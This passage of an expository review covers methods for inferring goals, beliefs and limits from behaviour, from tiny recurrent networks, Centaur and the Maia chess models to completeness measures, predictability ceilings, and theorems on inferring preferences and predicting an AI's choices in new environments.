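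Edits to desires worked better than edits to beliefs. Halfway along the route, replacing a pedestrian's preferences with those for another category raised the total probability of destinations in that category by 13 to 34 percentage points on average. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. Doering and colleagues then made the same edits to the simulated pedestrians and let them choose again. The network's top prediction matched the pedestrian's new choice in 6 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the edit and the setting.

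The training also relied on the simulator for each pedestrian's true preferences and beliefs, which recordings of real people don't contain. Doering and colleagues suggest using past destinations as a sign of people's preferences. For beliefs, they suggest looking for people who change their route only after an announcement that a service has stopped, since the change shows when they learned of it. These signs would be noisy, and beliefs are already harder to infer than preferences.

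### Small networks for people and animals

Observers usually have far less data on each real animal or person than on each simulated agent. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) therefore uses networks with very few units, often one to four. Each unit stores a value that changes after every trial, so the number of units limits how many summaries of the past the model can carry forward. The network receives the last action, its outcome and any reward, updates these values and gives a probability for each possible next action.

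In one of their tasks, an animal chooses between two options, one of which is rewarded more often. The better option occasionally switches without warning. In more complex versions, the choice only affects the probability of reaching each of two further states, which have their own chances of reward. The researchers fitted networks to individual monkeys, rats and mice and compared them with more than 30 established models, including some that learn values from rewards and others that use Bayes' rule. For a fair comparison, they scored every model on trials not used to fit it.

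The small networks predicted the animals better in every dataset. Two units were best for monkeys in the switching task and four for mice in the most complex task, and larger networks did no better. This suggests that an observer needs only a handful of numbers about the past to predict these animals about as well as possible. A single number can be a running average over hundreds of trials, so the animals may still remember more than the last few. They may also have much more memory than a simple task requires.

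The networks also predicted the animals better than models of an ideal Bayesian observer with full knowledge of the task did. The animals did not behave optimally, so assuming that they did would have led to wrong predictions. However, the networks had 4 to 40 times as many adjustable parameters as the established models. To check whether this flexibility had skewed the results, Ji-An and colleagues simulated agents that followed known rules. The small networks predicted these agents as well as the true rules did, and the best network had as many internal variables as the agent it predicted.

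When the model has one unit, its state is a single number that corresponds to how strongly the animal prefers one of the two options. The observer can see the model's entire strategy in a graph of how this preference changes after each combination of choice and reward. Among other patterns, such graphs showed learning rates that vary and a tendency to repeat choices that depends on the animal's current preference, both of which many standard models miss.

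This flexibility requires more data. The networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per animal before they outperformed the established models. In the human experiments, each person completed only 150 to 200. Ji-An and colleagues solved this by first training a large network on data from all individuals. They then trained a small network on each individual's trials to match the large network's probabilities instead of the actual choices. A probability of 0.7 contains more information than a single choice, and it also reflects what other individuals tend to do. For one representative mouse, this cut the number of trials required from 3,000 to 350.

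The researchers applied the method to three human tasks with 918 to 1,961 participants each. Networks with 5 to 20 units now predicted people's choices best, perhaps because these tasks offered more options and people think about them in more complicated ways. Networks with two to four units still predicted choices better than established models with the same number of internal variables.

Errors are a useful part of the training data. In *Setting up for failure*, Radmard (2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce the full range of responses in a cognitive task, including the mistakes that people and animals typically make. The networks' internal activity matched features of recordings from macaque brains, while the activity of networks trained only to perform well did not.

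Networks can also be trained with specified limits. *Computational basis of hierarchical and counterfactual information processing* inferred people's limits from their behaviour, then trained networks on the same task with different subsets of those limits. Networks without limits found the optimal strategy, which people did not use. The network with all the limits matched people's responses most closely. This approach requires a theory of the limits, but training finds the strategy that goes with them.

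### A language model trained on psychology experiments

Ji-An and colleagues trained separate networks for each task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) aimed for a single model of people's behaviour in many kinds of experiment. They further trained a large language model on Psych-101, a collection of psychological experiments, and called the result Centaur. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, a paper by critics of the model, reports that Centaur predicted people's individual responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments.

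Centaur also captures some differences between people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines its behaviour on a two-step task that psychologists use to tell planning from habit. Some people repeat whatever was rewarded last time, others consider how likely each first choice is to lead to each second stage, and many do some of both. When Centaur plays the task by itself, its runs show a similar spread, even though it has no explicit mechanism for planning the first choice.

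The critics' most relevant objection here is that the most basic limits of human thinking do not apply to Centaur. They report that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when they make simple changes to an experiment or give it absurd instructions. Human memory limits, for example, may not apply because a language model can still read a list of digits in its input when it answers, while a person who has just heard the list has to remember it.

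*CogBattery* (2026) compared 54 other language models with people on classic memory tests. The models correctly repeated lists of nine digits in the original order 75 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for people. When the task was to repeat three digits in reverse order, the models were right 61 per cent of the time and people 96 per cent. *CogBattery* does not treat these scores as measures of memory capacity, because the models can see the digits throughout. But the scores do show that an observer who used such a model to stand in for a person could overestimate the person's performance on some tasks and underestimate it on others.

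Further training on human data can reduce these errors within the range of that data. The Psych-101 dataset includes memory tasks such as digit span, and *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports how well smaller language models trained on it predict people's responses to these tasks. A model with no memory limit can still achieve a low loss on such tasks. If the training lists stop at nine digits, a model can learn how often people fail at each length without learning what they would do with a list of fifty.

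*Not Even Wrong* (2025) goes further and argues that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition, since the same method would probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a mind produced them. This is a serious problem for a theory of how people think. It matters less for predicting the next choice in a familiar kind of experiment, which Centaur does very well. The memory objection matters for both purposes, because Centaur's predictions will go wrong when the list gets longer.

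### Are weaker chess players harder to predict?

Chess offers a huge supply of recorded choices by people of known skill, which most psychology experiments lack. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) used games from the website Lichess to train a set of networks called Maia, each on games by players of a particular strength. The networks learn to predict the move a person would make, and they don't search through possible continuations.

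At its best, each Maia model predicted more than half of players' moves exactly. The weaker models were most accurate on the lowest-rated players in the test, and the stronger models on the highest-rated.

The Maia models trained on weaker players did best at predicting the weakest players, so weak players must have habits of their own that a model can learn. If weak players were just strong players with more random error, a model trained on them would learn to predict the same moves as a model trained on strong players. Both models would then do best on the strongest players, who choose those moves most consistently.

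Mistakes are nevertheless harder to predict than good moves. The researchers measured the quality of each move by how much it lowered the player's chance of winning, as judged by the chess engine Stockfish, and found that Maia was less accurate on worse moves. But Maia almost always predicted even serious blunders better than Leela, a chess network trained to win, so blunders have some regularity.

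*Maia-2* (2024) found that the original Maia models for players rated around 1100 and 1900 lost much of their accuracy on players outside their own level. Maia-2 replaces them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs, so it can adjust to a weak player facing a strong one. It predicted moves of almost every quality better than the original models. Maia-2 resembles the ToMnet trained on a mixture of random agents, except that it receives the player's rating and does not have to infer it.

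None of these models is designed to represent how a player thinks. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) describes this as the main difference between Maia and its own method, and claims a 25 per cent improvement in predicting moves.

It is still unclear whether weaker players are harder to predict overall. They make more of the mistakes that models predict badly. But moves are also harder to predict in positions with many good moves than in positions with only one, and players of different strengths tend to reach different positions. A fair test would predict each group with a model trained on players of its own level and compare the groups on positions with a similar number of good moves.

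## Checking whether a model of an agent can be trusted

Maia predicts more than half of chess players' moves in recorded games. To judge that score, an observer needs further evidence about how many of the other moves anyone could have predicted, and whether the model would do as well with new players and unusual positions.

### Four checks, starting with simulated agents

The easiest check is for the observer to simulate agents with known goals and limits, give the method only their actions, and compare its estimates with the true values. The method fails if its estimates are consistently too high or too low, or stay imprecise however many actions it is given. It may also fail to distinguish certain values, as Zhu and colleagues' filter did at first with forgetting rates of 0.4 and 0.6. The observer should then look for a situation in which agents with those values behave differently.

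Real people can't replace the simulated agents at this stage because there would be no true values to check against. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that asking people what they want wouldn't solve this, since interpreting the answers would require assumptions about the same biases researchers were trying to measure.

The simulated agents should provide only as much data as the real ones will, and some should break the model's assumptions, for instance by forgetting only when distracted. If the method is as confident about the agents that break the assumptions as it is about the others, its confidence about a real person isn't evidence that the model is right.

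The next check is to test the model on real agents it has never seen. The observer has to set aside whole agents, because a model trained on half of someone's choices can predict the other half from that person's habits. The model fails if its loss is much higher on new agents than on familiar ones, or higher than that of a simple baseline, such as one that predicts each action from how often agents take it overall. A good average can hide agents that the model predicts badly. For example, Liu and Gershman's theory described most of their 75 participants well, but 13 behaved quite differently.

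The observer then tests the model on whole kinds of situation left out of training, because randomly chosen rounds are too similar to the ones it trained on. A model can fail this check by making worse predictions, as Centaur might with a list of fifty digits, or by needing new parameter values for each situation. For example, the inattentive agent in the corridor errs on one run in ten whether a correct turn earns 4 points or 8. A wrong turn loses 0.1 points, so the two turns differ by 4.1 points in the first case and 8.1 in the second. An observer who fits softmax choice to the agent's turns therefore gets a $\beta$ of 0.54 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. $\beta$ is supposed to describe the agent, so this change is a sign that the model is wrong, even though it fits each case perfectly.

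The most demanding check is to change what the agent can see or how long it must remember, and compare its behaviour with a forecast made beforehand. Suppose an agent in a five-step corridor turns right on 59 per cent of runs after a right sign. Two explanations fit this result, if the agent turns left whenever it doesn't know which way to turn. It may forget the sign with a probability of 0.1 at each step, or it may overlook the sign on 41 per cent of runs but never forget it once seen.

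| Change to the corridor | Forecast if it forgets | Forecast if it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% turn right | 59% turn right |
| A second sign one step before the junction | 90% | 83% |
| Ten steps instead of five | 35% | 59% |

A longer corridor is the better test because the forecasts are further apart. With 50 runs, the observer would pick the right explanation about 96 per cent of the time. If the agent turned right on 80 per cent of runs, both models would be wrong.

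The observer should also change something that the agent supposedly can't perceive, as Young did with his rats. The model then predicts no change in behaviour, so any consistent change counts against it. With people and animals, the first few runs after a change are the most useful, because a person who notices that the corridor has become longer may start repeating the sign to themselves.

### Separating the agent's randomness from the model's errors

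Putting the agent in the same situation many times is the most direct way to find out whether a high log loss comes from the model or from the agent's randomness. Suppose a pedestrian crosses on 70 of 100 identical trials, while the model gives crossing a probability of 30 per cent. The pedestrian's choices have an entropy of 0.88 bits, and the model's average log loss is 1.37 bits. Even a perfect model with the same information would have an average loss of 0.88 bits, so the model's error accounts for the other 0.49.

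It is hard to make the trials identical. People remember earlier trials and get bored, but an observer can restart a program from the same memory state. An agent may also be responding to something the observer didn't hold constant. Rawat and Rust (2026) point out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the best policy in a standard decision model almost always picks one action with certainty, whereas most policies researchers estimate from data are random. Economists reconcile the two by assuming that the decision maker knows things the researcher doesn't. The 0.88 bits are therefore a limit only for an observer with the same information as this one.

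Observers often have too few repeats of any one situation, but can pool many situations. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, define a model's completeness as the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{baseline error} - \text{model's error}}{\text{baseline error} - \text{lowest achievable error}}$$

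The baseline is a naive rule such as guessing at random. A table that lists every combination of features in the data, with the best prediction for each, gives an estimate of the lowest achievable error. The data are split into ten parts, and the table is filled in from nine of them and tested on the tenth, until each part has served as the test. The same splitting and testing gives the model's error.

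A model's completeness can differ sharply from what its raw error suggests. Cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people value gambles, had a mean squared error of 67.38 when predicting the sure amount of money people considered equal in value to a lottery. Despite this seemingly large error, the theory was 95 per cent complete, so a better theory using the same features could gain little. The best existing model of how people imitate random sequences was only 24 per cent complete, so people's invented coin tosses evidently contain far more regularity than psychologists and economists have described.

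The table works only when each combination of features comes up many times. The random-sequence task used seven binary features, which gave 128 combinations. A finer table would have had too few cases in each row, as with the long memory windows. Fudenberg and colleagues compared their tables with an algorithm better suited to small datasets, and the tables did slightly better.

Completeness also depends on which features the observer records. Suppose guessing has a loss of 1 bit per choice, a model has a loss of 0.9, and the table has a loss of 0.8. The model is 50 per cent complete. If the observer starts recording where the agent looked and the table's loss falls to 0.5, the same model is only 20 per cent complete, although its predictions haven't changed.

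A model can also score highly because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. The worry about bounded rationality from the start has been that some set of limits can make nearly any behaviour look optimal. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes as a test of how well the model can fit made-up datasets. If a model with adjustable limits fits made-up choices nearly as well as real ones, its fit to the real ones is weak evidence for the model. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) suggests that more complete models tend to be less restrictive.

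Completeness normally measures how well a model predicts with its best-fitting parameters, which an observer who meets a new agent doesn't know yet. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a version that scores all of a theory's predictions, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. A theory that puts a lot of weight on badly fitting parameter values gets a lower score.

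### A ceiling on predicting where people go

Song and colleagues took a different approach in 2010, using the location records of mobile phone users. They estimated the entropy of each person's movements from the order of the places visited, then converted it to the highest accuracy any predictor could reach. With $S$ for the entropy in bits per step, $N$ for the number of places and $\Pi$ for the maximum accuracy, the conversion is

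$$S = H(\Pi) + (1-\Pi)\log_2(N-1)$$

where $H(\Pi)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\Pi$. For someone with ten places and an entropy of 1 bit, the ceiling is 86 per cent. *On Predictability of Time Series* (2018) reports that the average ceiling in Song and colleagues' data was 93 per cent.

Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that the gap between the best existing algorithm and such a ceiling shows how much room there is to improve, so when the gap is small, more work on algorithms would bring little. Later studies have shown that the mobility ceiling must be used with care.

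Much of the 93 per cent comes from people staying where they are. If someone moves twice a day, their location is the same as an hour earlier in 22 hours out of 24. Always predicting no movement would therefore be right 92 per cent of the time, but it would miss every trip. *On Predictability of Time Series* describes later work on predicting only which place comes next, and another refinement that takes the layout of the real world into account.

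The entropy estimate can also be wrong. Song and colleagues used a compression algorithm, because regular sequences compress well. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that this usually overestimates the entropy of short records, which makes the ceiling too low. If compression gave 1.5 bits for the person with ten places, the ceiling would be 77 per cent, and a good predictor could exceed it. *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* (2018) finds that published ceilings disagree, and argues that converting entropy into a ceiling requires a known probability distribution, which researchers don't have for human movement.

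Even when the entropy is right, the accuracy ceiling calculated from it may be impossible to reach. Suppose there are ten places, and at each step the person is equally likely to go to either of two of them, with the pair changing over time. The entropy is 1 bit and the ceiling is 86 per cent, but even an observer who knows the pair at each step can expect to guess right only half the time. A model far below the ceiling may therefore be as good as possible. Log loss avoids this problem because its lowest possible average is the entropy, so it doesn't require converting entropy into an accuracy ceiling.

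### Why behaviour may not separate goals from limits

A model can predict an agent's behavior perfectly and still be wrong about what the agent wants. For example, if an agent always chooses food A over food B, at least four explanations fit that behavior.

| What the agent wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| A more than B | Takes the best option |
| B more than A | Takes the worst option |
| Neither | Takes A out of habit |
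| To do exactly what it does, whatever that is | Takes the best option |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the rule that turns goals into actions a planner. They prove that for any behaviour and any goal, some planner produces that behaviour from that goal. Observing the agent in more situations doesn't reveal which goal it has, because an agent that always picks the worst option by its own preferences behaves the same in every situation as one with the opposite preferences that always picks the best.

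Preferring the simplest explanation does not single out the first one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner. A few extra lines can turn a program for the agent's behaviour into the third or fourth explanation. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few lines, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first.

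Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account of a person is likely to be longer than the empty ones, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple method for inferring preferences. The argument also depends on the programming language used to measure length, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

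The proof assumes the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to predict. The ambiguity matters to someone who wants to help the agent and needs to know which food to bring. It also matters if the agent's limits might change. Teaching the agent to choose better would make it switch if it wants B, but not if it wants A.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that the task can be done. People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from behaviour alone. Modest assumptions may be enough to narrow the list of explanations. An observer who assumes that agents don't systematically choose the worst option can drop the second explanation. If the observer also assumes that more food is never worse than less, offering three portions of B against one of A will distinguish a mild preference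 for A from a habit of choosing it.

Varied goals can reveal a great deal about an agent's picture of the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an observer who knows the agent's goals but not what it has learned about its surroundings. The observer repeatedly offers the agent a choice between two goals that it can't both achieve. A competent agent tends to pursue the one with the better chance of success, so its choices contain information about those chances. From them, the observer can estimate the probability $p$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

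$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $n$ is the longest sequence of subgoals the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. With $p = 0.5$, $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07. The proof requires competence but not perfect rationality. It assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world, so it doesn't cover agents with limited perception. Richens and colleagues also show that we can't learn anything about these probabilities from the behavior of an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if it does so perfectly.

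### Small errors about rationality

Assumptions about how an agent chooses can also mislead the observer. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the standard assumptions are wrong in most applications and seek the exact conditions under which each still gives a usable answer. Their later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), finds that with many common assumptions, even an arbitrarily small error about the agent's behaviour, how much it discounts the future or how its world works can leave the observer with no guarantee of inferring its goals accurately.

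This can happen when an agent is almost indifferent. If it takes A on 50.1 per cent of trials, an observer who assumes softmax choice will infer that it prefers A, but at 49.9 per cent the observer will infer the opposite, so a tiny error in the record can reverse the inferred preference. The missing guarantees concern the worst case, though, and an observer may still do well when an agent's preferences are strong. Checks on simulated agents can show how much a particular error matters in practice.

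### When biased agents reveal more

Chan and colleagues found that a biased agent's goals can be easier to learn than a perfectly rational agent's. They simulated agents with various biases, gave the observer the correct model of each, and measured how much probability the observer gave to the agent's true goals. Their first tests used 20 small random worlds with 64 possible sets of goals. Each bias, at some strength, made the agent's goals easier to infer than a rational agent's, except for one that changed how agents perceived gains and losses. With 30 recorded actions, the goals of agents that were too optimistic about good outcomes were easiest to infer.

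In one driving simulation, a driver has to merge between two cars. The observer starts with four equally likely possibilities for what the driver cares about, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in all four cases. A driver who plans three or five steps ahead merges in some cases, but goes off the road to overtake if they care enough about speed.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained about the driver's goals | Match between true and inferred goals (1 is perfect) |
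|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 bits | 0.999 |
| 5 | 0.81 bits | 0.940 |
| 7 | 0.01 bits | 0.350 |

The last column comes from a different inference method, which gave the same ranking. Random choice can similarly help an observer infer what an agent values. If A is worth more than B, a perfect chooser always takes A, whether the difference is 1 point or 3. A softmax agent with $\beta = 1$ takes A 73 per cent of the time when the difference is 1 point and 95 per cent when it is 3, so an observer with enough trials can work out how much more the agent values A.

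An agent can reveal more about its goals without being easier to predict. The driver who looks seven steps ahead will merge whatever they care about, so an observer can predict the merge without knowing their goals. What the short-sighted driver does depends on how much they care about speed, so the observer has to find that out first.

The benefit also depends on modelling the bias correctly. When the observer in Chan and colleagues' study treated biased agents as rational with some random error, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. In one gridworld, a short-sighted agent goes to the reward at the bottom because it doesn't look far enough ahead to consider the one at the top. An observer that assumes the agent plans far ahead concludes that the bottom reward must be worth nearly as much as the top one, or more.

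In the example with two foods and a wall, this loss can grow quickly. Suppose the agent prefers B but can't see it behind the wall, while the observer assumes the agent can see everything. Before the agent acts, the observer gives the true preference a probability of 50 per cent, for a loss of 1 bit. Each time the agent takes A, the observer becomes more confident that it prefers A, so the loss rises to 3.3 bits after the first time and 6.4 bits after the second.

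A rough model of the bias is often enough to avoid the worst errors. In many of the tests, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed random error. An observer with the wrong theory of short-sightedness also did better, whether they mistook a driver who looks a fixed number of steps ahead for one who cares less and less about the future, or the reverse. However, Chan and colleagues warn that an observer still needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased agent than from a rational one. Their agents were all simulated, so it is not yet known how often this is possible with people.

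### Predicting choices in a new environment

An observer who knows an agent's goals may still not know what it will do in a new environment, because that depends on what the agent thinks would happen there. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour in the old environment. They call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one of its options, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. When the agent has only two options, the two definitions are equivalent.

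Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In training, 40 per cent of patients had a certain blood pressure. All of these patients did well on treatment 1, and half did well on treatment 0. The AI will now treat patients who also take a second drug that sets everyone's blood pressure to that value. It knows about the drug, and the observer wants to know which treatment it will choose.

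Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent respond at the new blood pressure, so the AI could make any prediction about them that fits its training.

| Treatment | Good outcomes among the 40% | Possible good outcomes among the other 60% | Possible total, as a share of all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% of all patients | 0–60% | 20–80% |
| 1 | 40% of all patients | 0–60% | 40–100% |

In the worst case for treatment 1, the AI believes that treatment 1 will help 40 per cent of patients and treatment 0 will help 80 per cent, so the advantage of treatment 1 is −0.4. In the worst case for treatment 0, the AI believes that treatment 0 will help 20 per cent and treatment 1 will help 100 per cent, so the advantage of treatment 0 is −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other one had a positive advantage even in its worst case. Neither does, so the observer can't rule out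 either.

The general condition allows for other information about the patient. Without any, and with outcomes that are either good ($Y=1$) or bad ($Y=0$), the observer can rule out treatment $d^*$ exactly when another treatment $d$ satisfies

$$P_d(Z=z,\, Y=1) + P_{d^*}(Z=z,\, Y=0) > 1$$

where $Z$ is blood pressure, $z$ is the level that the drug produces, and the subscript shows which treatment the patients received in training. To rule out treatment 0, the sum is $0.4 + 0.2$, which falls short by 0.4. If the patients at that level responded in the same way but made up more than two thirds of the training population, the sum would exceed 1 and the observer could predict treatment 1. Behaviour therefore says more about a new environment when its conditions were common in the old one.

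This result relies on the strong assumptions that the AI always chooses what it believes is best and correctly predicts the effects of both treatments in the training environment. The observer must also know what counts as a good outcome and have seen the results of both treatments. Bellot and colleagues then relax some of these assumptions. The table gives the worst-case advantage of each treatment.

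| Assumption | Treatment 1 over 0 | Treatment 0 over 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's model of the training environment is exact | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Its probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 (total variation distance) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| It pursues its own idea of health, which holds in at least 90% of cases where the recorded outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| It pursues its own idea of health, with no known link to the recorded outcome | −1 | −1 |

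A value of −1 means that the observer has learned nothing. The observer also learns nothing if the AI knows that something about blood pressure has changed but the observer has no information about what changed or what effects it has. If the AI only approximately maximizes its expected reward, the observer can rule out a treatment only when its disadvantage is large enough for the AI to notice.

The range narrows if the observer watches the AI in several environments and has an accurate model of each. It also narrows if the observer knows something about what causes what, for instance that a measured variable accounts for any link between blood pressure and outcomes other than a direct effect.

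Neither Bellot and colleagues nor the other works discussed above show that knowing the limits of an agent's perception or memory would tighten these bounds, but it is reasonable to infer that it sometimes would. Suppose nobody tells the AI about the second drug and it can't measure blood pressure. Its observations and memory are then the same as in training, where treatment 1 helped 60 per cent of patients overall and treatment 0 helped 40 per cent. By the earlier argument about unseen changes, it will keep choosing treatment 1, whatever it would have believed about the drug. If someone does tell the AI but it sometimes forgets, the observer faces the original uncertainty whenever the AI remembers, and also has to work out how often it remembers.
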